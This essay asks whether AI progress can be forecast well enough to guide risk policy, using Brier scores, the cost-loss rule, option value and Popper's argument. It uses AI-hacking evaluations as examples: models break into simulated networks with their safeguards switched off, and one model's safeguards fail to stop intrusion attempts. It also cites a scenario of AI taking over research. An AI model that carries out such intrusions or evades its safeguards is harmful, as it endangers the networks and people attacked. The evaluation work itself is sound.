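# Can AI progress be predicted well enough to guide risk policy today?

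## What is to be predicted, and what the prediction is for

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, when, and how that will affect people. Forecasters extrapolate measured trends, survey experts, run prediction markets and write scenarios. Governments are interested because they face decisions about harms that have not happened yet, such as AI help with biological weapons or large-scale automated hacking. A rule against a future harm relies on a forecast, even if nobody wrote it down.

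Some people think such forecasts are close to worthless. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea of what was coming, and that nobody is good at foreseeing even the medium-term results of a radical new technology. He advised "radical agnosticism" about specific stories of AI doom. Another economist, John Cochrane, drew a policy conclusion in a 2026 Cato Institute podcast. He said that no regulator told Orville Wright how to set his flaps, and that governments can react to AI's problems if and when they occur.

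On the other side, a study from the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), argues that trends in computing power and investment do help predict AI progress. It adds that planners do not need to agree on probabilities before they prepare. Defence staffs, for example, can plan for a war over Taiwan while disagreeing about how likely it is. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, similarly argues that regulators do not need to wait for exact measurements of a danger before they address it.

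The camps are less distinct than this suggests. In July 2026 more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a call to prepare for the economic effects of much more powerful AI. Fortune (2026) quoted Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, as saying that "we are driving in the fog". Cowen signed too. Cochrane objects to the statement because its signatories want to steer something they admit they do not understand. Korinek and Cochrane report much the same ignorance but draw opposite conclusions from it, which suggests that "can we predict AI?" is more than one question.

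### Where AI stands in December 2026

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second *International AI Safety Report* in February. The report surveys the evidence and grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park. They reported that AI systems had reached gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions and had almost a billion users. AI agents (systems that act on a computer with little supervision) could reliably finish some coding tasks that take a programmer half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The same systems still failed at tasks such as counting the objects in a picture.

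Those figures soon went out of date, and recent progress, for example in hacking, has tended to be faster than forecast. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, one of the tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a test on a harder simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every attempt. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do, and a member of the public using the ordinary product might get much less. In its own response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber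 capability demands a response* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that AI progress changes the risk calculation for all organisations.

### Four things that "predicting AI" can mean

An official worried about AI-aided hacking could ask any of these:

- How much computing power and money will go into the next models?
- How hard a network will the best model be able to break into by the end of 2027?
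- What will the attacks look like?
- How likely is an attack that amounts to a national catastrophe?

People call all four "predicting AI", but they need different evidence, and the official can learn almost nothing about the others from a good answer to one.

The inputs to AI progress include computing power, money and data. Some are visible early because companies announce their spending before they build the data centres. Bengio and colleagues put the announced investment at hundreds of billions of dollars, and the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions. Sarma and colleagues regard computing power as one of the better signals because its growth follows from the economics of hardware. But little in a forecast of inputs is specific to hacking, since the skills that let a model write working software also let it help write malware, and the same spending develops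 both. Computing power also matters when a model is used, because models often do better when they can work through more intermediate steps before they answer.

The **capability trajectory** is the path over time of what the best AI systems can do, measured on stated tasks. AISI tracks hacking ability with a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. A model with an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin.

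AISI describes its fitted curve as an imperfect model and not a prediction, but anyone who extends the curve is making a prediction. That prediction is usually best stated as a bound, meaning a limit that a quantity will be above or below by a given date, with a stated level of confidence. It also covers only the stated tasks. AISI's horizon applies to tasks like those in its narrow test suite, and a simulated company network still differs from the network of a real bank, where staff watch the logs.

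A forecast of AI capability does not cover the form a threat will take. An ability to hack causes harm only when somebody uses it, or a system acts on its own, against a particular target and gets past its defences. Bengio and colleagues could not say whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls and cyber security, cites an NCSC observation that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

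What a harm will look like can be described at three levels of detail:

- Its *kind* is the sort of harm, here AI-aided hacking.
- Its *mechanism* is how the harm comes about, for instance through automated discovery of flaws in software.
- Its *particulars* are who, when, where and how large.

*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) quotes the NCSC's assessment that AI will almost certainly make intrusions more effective, and so raise the frequency and intensity of cyber threats through 2027. This forecast gives a kind of harm, a direction and a date, but doesn't specify the victims or the amount of damage. The paper's own forecast includes a mechanism. Because AI cuts the time, skill and money that each phase of an attack requires, defenders should expect less and less time between an intruder's first foothold and the damage.

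The mechanism of a risk can change while its kind stays the same. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that until 2025, the documented misuse of language models mostly consisted of helping human attackers write better phishing messages, develop malware faster, translate and research targets. By the middle of 2026, models were carrying out whole intrusions on their own in tests. A forecast that "AI will help hackers write better phishing emails" would have been right about the kind of risk but behind on the mechanism. *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (Harvard Law Today, 2026) reports that in November 2026 scholars at Harvard Law School debated how government should respond to a cyberattack involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A forecaster could have had the kind and the mechanism right without foreseeing particulars such as which company would be involved.

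The claim that nobody can know the shape of future AI threats may refer to particular events or to whole kinds of harm. Few people claim to foresee particular events. The more worrying possibility is that analysts have missed whole kinds of harm. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) think this is the central weakness of current risk analysis, because analysts cannot assign a probability to an event that none of them has imagined, and they tend to imagine events that resemble the past.

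A forecast of the probability of a catastrophe is a single number. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) includes catastrophic cyber harm among the scenarios that AI companies' safety policies often consider, and treats a catastrophe as something on a national or global scale. To estimate the chance of one by 2030, a forecaster has to judge capability and the form of the attack, then guess at the defences and at who would want to carry it out, and the errors in these steps accumulate.

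Published estimates of overall AI risk differ widely. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to Cowen, the blogger Scott Alexander gave a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction and mentioned a survey in which the median AI researcher seemed to be at 5 to 10%. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that experts disagree but still recommends attention to early design choices. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make predictions in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, but decline to give probabilities for them.

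The predicted date for AI's "arrival" can shift by decades depending on what "arrival" means. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116.

### How to score a forecast

It is hard to judge a forecaster's probabilities from a single question, because an event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five. It becomes easier over many questions. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80% of the events they put at 80% occur.

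The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, turns a record into a number. For one forecast it is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Suppose that in April 2026 a forecaster had given an 80% chance that an AI system would break into a simulated network with no planted weak spot before the end of the year. It happened, so the forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, where lower is better. If it had not happened, the score would have been (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

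Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful, as average Brier scores over many questions show. If 10 of 20 questions turn out "yes", a forecaster who says 50% each time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25, but these forecasts don't separate the likelier events from the less likely ones. A colleague says 80% on ten of the questions, of which eight turn out "yes", and 20% on the other ten, of which two do. She is also perfectly calibrated, but she scores 0.16, which is better because lower scores are better, since she could tell which events were likelier. The Brier score also gives her no reason to exaggerate. If she believes the chance is *b* and states *p*, her expected score is (*p* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*), which is lowest when she states what she believes.

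Scoring forecasts this way works well for questions that come in large numbers and resolve soon, such as those about next year's hacking tests, but badly for a catastrophe that can happen at most once. If humanity survives, Alexander's 33% gets a score of about 0.11 and a rival's 5% gets 0.0025, which is weak evidence that the rival reasoned better. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Few forecasts have resolved even on more ordinary questions about advanced AI, and Sarma and colleagues list this among the field's main weaknesses.

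### Why not wait and see?

Governments need forecasts because they often cannot wait for a harm to appear and then fix it cheaply. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its effects to justify the change. By the time the effects are plain, other technologies and habits have developed around it, which makes change slow and expensive.

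*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could have changed the design and use of cars with little trouble, but nobody could have anticipated air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Decades later people knew about the damage, but too much depended on cars as they were to change them easily.

Collingridge gave up on prediction. He advised decision-makers to prefer choices that are easy to correct, where people discover a mistake quickly and can undo it at small cost. Croy objects that following this advice also requires forecasts. Keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and someone has to decide how much to spend and what to watch for. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have set a budget for monitoring it either. Croy also thinks Collingridge made the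 choice too stark, since prediction is a matter of degree. He argues that in 1990 nobody could foresee every consequence of adopting electric cars, but people could forecast them much better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of the automobile.

Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem for AI and call it the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. AI differs from the car mostly in how fast it develops. *Radical Optionality*, a 2026 essay on AI governance, contrasts the decades that earlier technologies took to spread with AI advances that come within months.

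Some steps are also irreversible. Once an open-weight model is released, anyone can download its trained parameters, and nobody can recall them. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced its model Kimi K3. A week later, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, a joint British and American government assessment found that Kimi K3 could complete a simulated intrusion from start to finish in one attempt out of ten, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. If a government first learns of such an ability from tests after a model's weights are released, it is too late to stop them from spreading.

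Defences have a lead time, which is the time between the decision to build a safeguard and the day it works. Suppose hardening a country's hospital networks takes three years. If the cyber time horizon doubled every 8 months throughout, models at the end would handle tasks about 23 times as long as at the start. If it doubled every 4.7 months, the tasks would be about 200 times as long. Whoever designs the safeguard has to forecast this growth, even if the forecast is no change.

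## When a forecast is accurate enough to act on

A forecast is accurate enough to act on if its likely errors would not change the best action. The same forecast can therefore be good enough for one decision and too inaccurate for another. A rough forecast of AI-aided hacking might be enough for a hospital to decide whether to keep offline copies of its records, but an insurer could not use it to set a premium.

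The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) proposes a related test. A forecast succeeds if people who use it make decisions that turn out better than they would have without it, so accuracy is desirable but not strictly required. Nobody can apply this test until the outcomes are known, but an official can check in advance whether the likely errors would change her decision, if she has some idea how large they are.

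### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have studied this problem for about a century, because a grower who hears that there is a 10% chance of frost still has to decide whether to heat the orchard. Their standard answer is the cost-loss rule, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives by comparing average costs. Suppose a safeguard costs *C* and prevents a loss *L* that would otherwise occur with probability *p*. Someone who buys the safeguard pays *C* whatever happens. Someone who doesn't buy it pays *L* if the event occurs and nothing if it doesn't, which averages *pL*. Buying is cheaper on average when *C* is less than *pL*, which means when

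*p* > *C*/*L*

Most safeguards prevent only part of the loss. If a safeguard averts a share *e*, the buyer pays *C* and still expects to lose (1 − *e*)*pL*. That total is lower than *pL* when

*p* > *C*/(*eL*)

The ratio *C*/*L* is often small. Richardson lists estimates of 2 to 5% for orchardists (from a 1977 study by the meteorologist Allan Murphy), 3% for drying raisins and 12.5% for gritting winter roads. Because ratios differ, the same forecast can be valuable to some people and worthless to others. In the winter of 2001–02, a yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead brought up to 40% of the savings of perfect forecasts for users with ratios near 30%, but none for users with ratios below 20% or above 60%. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users, because each could act at their own threshold. Meteorologists still use the rule to judge forecasts of extreme rain, for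 example in *MW-Nowcast* (2026).

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent a cyberattack that does $50 billion of damage. It is worth buying if the probability of the attack is above 1/50, or 2%. At a probability of 5%, the expected loss without the safeguard is $2.5 billion, and at 40% it is $20 billion. Both are more than $1 billion, so two forecasters who disagree by a factor of eight should both advise the government to buy the safeguard. At 0.5%, the expected loss is $250 million, and the government should not buy it. The government therefore has to resolve a disagreement between 0.5% and 5% before it can decide.

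Wrongly declining the safeguard can also cost far more than wrongly buying it. A government that declines it when the true probability is 40% loses an average of $19 billion, while one that buys it when the true probability is 0.5% wastes an average of $750 million.

The decision also depends on how well the safeguard works. If it would avert only a quarter of the damage, the threshold for acting rises to 8%, and the forecasts of 5% and 40% no longer lead to the same decision. A government might then learn more from testing the safeguard than from commissioning another forecast.

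The rule also minimises average cost, which suits a grower who faces frost every spring better than a government that faces a few very large risks. As the loss *L* grows, the threshold for acting falls towards zero, and critics object that very large losses then dominate the calculation.

### Accuracy, precision and calibration

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished a forecast's quality, meaning how well it matches events, from its value, meaning how much it benefits the people who use it. The two can differ, as they did in a famous case from 1884, when J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of his tornado forecasts. According to Murphy's *The Finley Affair* (1996), 96.6% of the 2,803 forecasts were correct. The geologist G. K. Gilbert soon pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

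Finley's forecasts were less accurate than Gilbert's alternative of always forecasting "no tornado", but much more useful. They caught 28 of the 51 tornadoes and gave 72 false alarms. Suppose that protecting a district costs 1 unit and an unprotected tornado costs 10. Acting on Finley's forecasts would have cost 330 units, with 100 spent on protection and 230 lost to the 23 tornadoes he missed. Acting on Gilbert's would have cost 510.

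Precision can also be a misleading guide to whether a forecast is good enough to act on. In the cyberattack example, a forecast of "between 5% and 40%" is vague, but it is enough for the government to decide because the whole range is above the 2% threshold. A forecast of "between 1.5% and 2.5%" is more precise but leaves the government undecided because the threshold lies inside the range.

A badly calibrated forecast can be useful too. If a forecaster always states double the true probability, the government makes a mistake only when the true probability is between 1% and 2%. But good overall calibration doesn't guarantee good decisions. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared a machine-learning weather model with a conventional one that did about equally well on standard measures for European temperatures 15 days ahead. It then simulated growers who used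 the forecasts to decide when to protect crops from frost. Compared with the conventional forecasts, the machine-learning forecasts cut costs by up to 15% for hardy crops, which die only in severe cold, but raised them by up to 11% for crops that mild cold can kill.

Raeth and Ludwig made up the growers' costs, so the percentages are illustrative, but the reason for the reversal applies more widely. Calibration matters most near the point where the best action changes, and an average over all temperatures can hide errors there.

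### Lead time

A government deciding whether to start a three-year project to harden its hospital networks needs to know only whether AI might become able to break into them within three years plus the time until it next reviews the decision. If the danger is further away, the government can decide later with better information, so it can ignore forecasts for 2040 this year.

The AI Security Institute's two estimates of the cyber time horizon's doubling time, 8 months and 4.7 months, show when a disagreement about speed matters. The table shows how long models would take to reach a dangerous level, depending on how far that level is above today's.

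| Dangerous time horizon | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Decision on a three-year safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times today's | 32 months | 19 months | Start now on either estimate |
| 64 times today's | 48 months | 28 months | Start now on the faster estimate; a year to spare on the slower |
| About 1,000 times today's | 80 months | 47 months | At least 11 months to spare on either estimate |

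In the first row, the forecasters' dates differ by more than a year, but the government should start work anyway. It may also want some stopgaps, since the safeguard would arrive 17 months late on the faster estimate. The choice between the two estimates matters only in the second row.

Recent models have exceeded even the faster trend, so the last row may leave less margin than it appears to. If the time horizon doubled every three months, models would reach 1,000 times today's level in 30 months, and the government would need to start now. It should therefore also check whether its decision would change if the rate were faster than either estimate.

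The most likely arrival date is often the wrong one to plan around. If forecasters see a 10% chance of the dangerous capability arriving within three years, and a 25% chance that somebody then uses it for the $50 billion attack, the combined probability is 2.5%. That is above the 2% threshold, even though the capability will probably arrive later. When a safeguard is cheap and the potential loss is large, the official mostly needs to know how soon the capability could plausibly arrive.

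Governments can make forecasting easier by shortening the time it takes to deploy a safeguard. If officials could deploy one in three months, a forecast covering the next few months would be enough.

### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

The cost-loss rule assumes a choice between acting now and never acting, but often people can also wait and learn more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed this option for the development of natural land. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains their argument with a forest. People who leave the forest standing can still clear it later, but they cannot restore it once it is cleared. If they may soon learn that the forest is worth more than they thought, they have a reason to wait. Economists call the expected gain from waiting for such information quasi-option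 value.

Waiting can be the better choice even when the probability is above the threshold. Suppose the government puts the chance of the cyberattack at 3% and cannot recover the $1 billion it spends on the safeguard. Buying now gains $0.5 billion on average, because 3% of $50 billion is $1.5 billion. But suppose tests next year will show, with equal chances, that the true probability is either 6% or zero. If the government waits, it will buy only if the probability is 6%, which gains $2 billion. Waiting therefore gains $1 billion on average, $0.5 billion more than buying now.

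This assumes that the attack cannot happen during the year of waiting. If a third of the danger fell in that year, waiting would have no advantage, and if more did, the government should buy the safeguard at once.

Irreversible consequences can be a reason to delay either a technology or a rule. Developers have a reason to wait before releasing a model's weights because nobody can recall them afterwards. Governments have a reason to wait before imposing a rule because, if it is badly aimed, companies can't recover what they spent complying with it. The OECD points to the same conflict in climate policy, where both the spending on emission controls and the warming that builds up while governments wait may be irreversible.

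The better delay depends partly on how people learn about the harm. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that society learns over time, regardless of how widely it uses the technology. They find that adoption should start slowly and speed up only once people are fairly sure no disaster is coming. Faster progress can justify slower adoption if the possible damage grows with the technology's abilities.

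Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people learn about harms only by using the technology. Suppose it brings benefits worth 1 a year, with a 40% chance that it also does damage worth 3 a year. The first year loses 0.2 on average but reveals whether the damage is real. A society that can then stop should go ahead, because the 60% chance of a harmless second year is worth 0.6. If it cannot stop, it must also count the 40% chance of a second harmful year, an average loss of 0.8, which makes full adoption a net loss on average. Gans finds that limited adoption can still make sense in such cases.

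Gans has in mind harms such as misinformation and job losses. His argument is weaker for a harm whose first appearance would be a catastrophe. It is also weaker for dangers that can be found without exposing anyone to them, for example by testing an AI system's hacking ability in a laboratory.

Real AI policy probably involves both ways of learning. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology that nobody can scale back. They recommend that the regulator cap how fast developers may scale it up and revise the cap as evidence comes in. In their model, this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how developers learn or what they want. The regulator still needs some forecast to set the first cap, but can correct the cap later.

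*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pausing AI development early to do safety research with pausing later. Later research may be more productive because the models are stronger, and its results have less time to go out of date, but a later pause leaves the earlier stages of development unprotected. The early pause is better if research is equally productive at both times and its results keep their value.

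Waiting is also worth little if nobody uses the time to learn. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms adopt AI, distinguishes waiting from paying for a small trial to learn more. It also cautions that an option has value only if its holder has a credible right to act later and limited losses in the meantime. John Cochrane's advice to deal with AI's problems if and when they occur depends on both conditions.

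### Harder cases

**The safeguard does harm if the forecast is wrong.** A limit on AI hacking skills, for instance, might stop defenders from using the same skills to find flaws in their own software. Suppose the safeguard does extra harm *H* whenever the attack would not have happened anyway. The buyer now expects to pay *C* + (1 − *p*)*H*, and the threshold becomes

*p* > (*C* + *H*)/(*L* + *H*)

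With *H* at $10 billion, the threshold in the cyberattack example rises from 2% to about 18%. A forecast of 5% is now a reason against the safeguard, while one of 40% is still a reason for it, so the government needs a better forecast than before.

Some legal scholars would drop the averaging when probabilities are very uncertain. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, recommends maximin, which means choosing the policy with the best worst case. Here the worst case is $11 billion with the safeguard and $50 billion without it, so officials using maximin would choose the safeguard even if the probability were one in a million. Tokson avoids that result by limiting maximin to catastrophic risks that are more than trivial, but officials then need a forecast to decide which risks are trivial.

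**The forecast changes what it predicts.** Suppose forecasters put the attack at 1% because they expect the government to build the safeguard. Because 1% is below its threshold for acting, the government cancels the project, and the probability rises to 5%. To avoid this, the government should ask for the probability of the attack both with and without the safeguard. Only one of these forecasts can be scored against events, because the government will either build the safeguard or not.

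A related problem is that people stop listening to public warnings after too many false alarms. Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, added this effect to the cost-loss model. With a cost-loss ratio of 1%, the best threshold for issuing a warning rose to about 30% in one version, and using it cut expected costs by more than half. That version assumed that high-probability forecasts were common and that most people still obeyed warnings. For rare events and a public with little patience for false alarms, the higher threshold saved less than 5%. Roulston and Smith chose a simple formula for how trust declines and note that the real relationship is poorly understood. Their result is a reason to be careful with public alarms, but it applies less to safeguards that a government can build without warning the public.

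**People disagree about the loss.** Suppose an AI company would bear only $5 billion of the $50 billion in damage. If it had to pay for the safeguard, its threshold would be 20%, while the threshold for society as a whole would be 2%. At a forecast of 5%, the company would reject the safeguard and the government would want it, although both accept the forecast. A more accurate forecast would settle the disagreement only if it moved the probability below 2% or above 20%. Some disputes that seem to be about predicting AI may be about *L*, or about who should pay *C*.

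Acemoglu and Lensman find that, for this reason, companies can adopt a technology too fast, and that taxes matched to the damage in each sector could correct this. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, are less optimistic about taxes, because developers also disagree about the risks and a regulator cannot see what each one believes. They propose that the regulator first decide whether a system can be released immediately or must go through a restricted trial, and then use the results of any trial to decide whether to allow release.

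## The argument that the form of future threats cannot be foreseen

Officials can use the cost-loss rule only if they can name a harm and give it at least a rough probability. Some philosophers deny that anyone can do this when the harm depends on discoveries nobody has made yet. If they are right, the official worried about AI-aided hacking has no basis for any estimate of *p*, even a range as wide as 5% to 40%.

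### Popper's argument

The best-known version comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Popper used "historicism" for the view that history follows laws, and that social scientists who know the laws can foretell its later stages. His main target was Marxism. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, from Naimisha Forest, sets out the argument from the book's preface, which has three main steps:

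1. The growth of knowledge has a strong influence on human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Popper defended this step by arguing that predicting a discovery would amount to making it. If somebody in 1957 had described the internet and how it would work, the idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper admitted that this short version is not a logical proof. In 1982 he published a longer argument meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

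Popper answered the objection that astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead by separating conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will happen"), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Karl Popper* explains. Most of science consists of conditional predictions. Astronomers can drop the "if" for eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, so they know that the conditions will still hold in 300 years. Human society is neither isolated nor repetitive, so predictions about it have to keep the "if".

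Popper also warned against mistaking trends for laws, and gave technical progress as an example. Unlike a law, which holds everywhere, a trend describes one period of history and can stop when the conditions behind it change. Popper thought a trend needs an explanation before anyone can rely on it, though he did not deny that trends exist or that they are useful to watch. It is fair to ask for such an explanation from anyone who extends a curve of AI capability.

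Popper still advised governments to act, but to pursue one specific goal at a time so that they could notice and correct unintended effects. Like Collingridge's similar advice, this works badly for irreversible harms.

### Prediction and prophecy

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, has turned Popper's argument into a general rule about forecasts. He told the podcaster Joe Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, that a legitimate prediction follows from a good explanation, meaning one that is hard to vary while still accounting for the facts. He calls a forecast prophecy when the forecaster claims to know what nobody can yet know.

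Deutsch gives the example of someone forecasting energy production in 1900. Physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could produce power, so the forecaster would have left out nuclear energy. Even if he had somehow been told about it, he might have predicted that nuclear power would replace fossil fuels by mid-century and that carbon dioxide would never build up in the atmosphere. He would still have been wrong, because he could not have known that an environmental movement would turn people against nuclear power.

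Deutsch is stricter than Popper in one respect. Zender, in *The Unknowable Future*, quotes him as denying that good explanations can give even the probability of outcomes that depend on new knowledge. That would rule out calibrated forecasts as well as confident ones. Logic alone cannot settle whether this claim is true, but it can be tested. If Deutsch is right, forecasters who assign probabilities to such outcomes should score no better over many questions than people who guess.

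Zender also recalls that in 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson declared that scientists had found all the important fundamental laws of physics. Relativity and quantum mechanics followed within a few decades. Michelson's mistake was to predict that little would change. So someone who takes Popper's argument seriously cannot assume that AI will stay roughly as it is, because that is also a forecast about the growth of knowledge.

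Followers of Popper and Deutsch have used these arguments against *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI systems could take over AI research and become far more capable than people by about the end of 2027. Brett Hall, who hosts a podcast about Deutsch's ideas, criticised it in a series of videos. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, draws on Hall's series to argue that forecasting the growth of knowledge is impossible in principle, however mathematical the forecast looks. On this view, defenders who say that only the scenario's dates may be wrong are still assuming that the outcome is inevitable. The blogger Christian Perone similarly criticises futurists who treat exponential curves as laws of history.

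The forum post itself predicts that AI will automate narrow mental tasks, will not cause long-term unemployment, and will not become truly creative until people understand minds much better. These predictions all depend on future discoveries, so if Popper's argument rules out *AI 2027*, it rules them out too.

### Testing the premises

Step 1 is hard to dispute for history as a whole, but it matters much more for some forecasts than for others. Popper limited his conclusion to developments that the growth of knowledge might influence. A forecast of AI-aided hacking in 2040 depends heavily on new knowledge, while a forecast that criminals will use today's models to attack hospitals with outdated software next year hardly depends on it.

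Deutsch objects that nobody can know which parts of the future will be affected by new knowledge. People might one day learn to move Mars, and then astronomers' predictions of its orbit would fail. Yet he also thinks it would take extreme changes in the human condition for people to affect Mars, whereas they are already affecting the atmosphere. If he can rank Mars and the atmosphere by how readily people could affect them, others can presumably rank forecasts about AI in a similar way.

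Step 2 conflates two things a forecaster might want to know about a discovery. One is its content, such as the text of a proof or the software flaw a hacker will exploit. The other is the level of performance it brings, such as whether a system will be able to prove theorems of a certain difficulty or break into a certain kind of network. Popper is right that nobody can state the content in advance without already having it. But people who don't know the solution to a problem often still expect somebody to find it. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* gives the example of television, which some people predicted at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build a set.

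Popper's longer proof has the same gap. A researcher who cannot work out next year's results today can still expect to have some. Likewise, a forecaster in April 2026 gave an 80% chance that a model would break into a simulated network with no planted weak spot, without needing to know how it would get in.

The Mises Wire essay favors the more direct objection that Popper made step 2 true by definition. He counts something as future knowledge only if nobody has it now, so anything successfully predicted doesn't count. The essay compares him to a professor who tells students they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can answer questions they don't know the answers to. That reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The essay accepts that the future will probably bring many unanticipated discoveries, since the past did. This extrapolation from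 history is a good reason for caution, but it isn't a logical proof.

### The mathematics of 2026

AI's recent results in mathematics are a good test of both the argument and the reply. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

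Nobody foresaw the content of these proofs, or the problems would already have been solved. But people could easily foresee that AI might one day solve problems like these, and surveys had been asking AI researchers for years when it would happen. Popper's argument does not apply to the accuracy of the researchers' dates, which is an empirical question.

The same results undermine a claim that many of Deutsch's followers rely on. The forum post says that language models only remix their training data and that making them larger will not produce new explanations. A proof that had escaped mathematicians for 35 years was not in the training data. A defender could narrow the claim, for example by arguing that a proof is not an explanatory theory in Deutsch's sense, or that people still chose which problems to work on. Either might be true, but neither would make a hospital safer, because a model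 does not need to choose the problem itself to find an unknown flaw in the hospital's software.

One of the 2026 results supports the sceptics, though. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses AI-generated algorithms that multiply two *n*-digit numbers in very slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps, which most experts had believed was impossible. Much of today's encryption depends on similarly unproven beliefs that certain calculations would take any attacker too long. So a forecaster could correctly predict the rise in AI's mathematical ability and still be surprised by what it makes possible.

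A forecast of performance also covers only the tasks that somebody thought to measure. A forecaster in 1900 could have tracked the efficiency of steam engines for years without learning anything about nuclear weapons. Separating content from performance answers Popper's claim that prediction is logically impossible, but it does not show that forecasters are measuring the right things.

### A reply from inside the Popperian camp

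Even if step 2 were sound, step 3 would not rule out every forecast. The Mises Wire essay points out that people might know some important developments in future history even if they cannot know all of them.

In *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, Masrani, an admirer of Popper, replies to Hall's claim that all predictions about people are prophecies. Masrani argues that Popper's proof covers only "the future course of human history" and does not rule out predictions about specific events, under specific conditions, at specific times. People can check afterwards whether the conditions held and whether the event happened.

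Masrani takes his examples of prophecy and legitimate prediction from the writings of Javier Milei, the economist who became president of Argentina in December 2023. He counts as prophecy Milei's claim that a technological singularity, a point at which technical progress would end scarcity, will come at some unspecified time. Milei also predicted that if Argentina lifted its currency controls and confidence did not recover strongly, inflation would climb to about 150% in a good case and 450% in a bad one. Masrani considers this a legitimate prediction, whether or not it is correct.

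One of Masrani's arguments is weaker than he suggests. He says that if predictions about people were always wrong, anyone could get them right by predicting the opposite. This defeats the claim that such predictions must fail, but a sceptic only needs to say that they are no better than guesses. His other main argument is better. Popper judged political institutions by how easily people can detect and remove bad rulers and policies. To detect a bad policy, people have to compare its results with what they expected, which they cannot do if nobody can predict anything about human behaviour.

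Popper also proposed social laws in the form of prohibitions. For example, he suggested that a government cannot put tariffs on farm goods and lower the cost of living at the same time. Much like a bound, such a prohibition narrows the possibilities without specifying what will happen.

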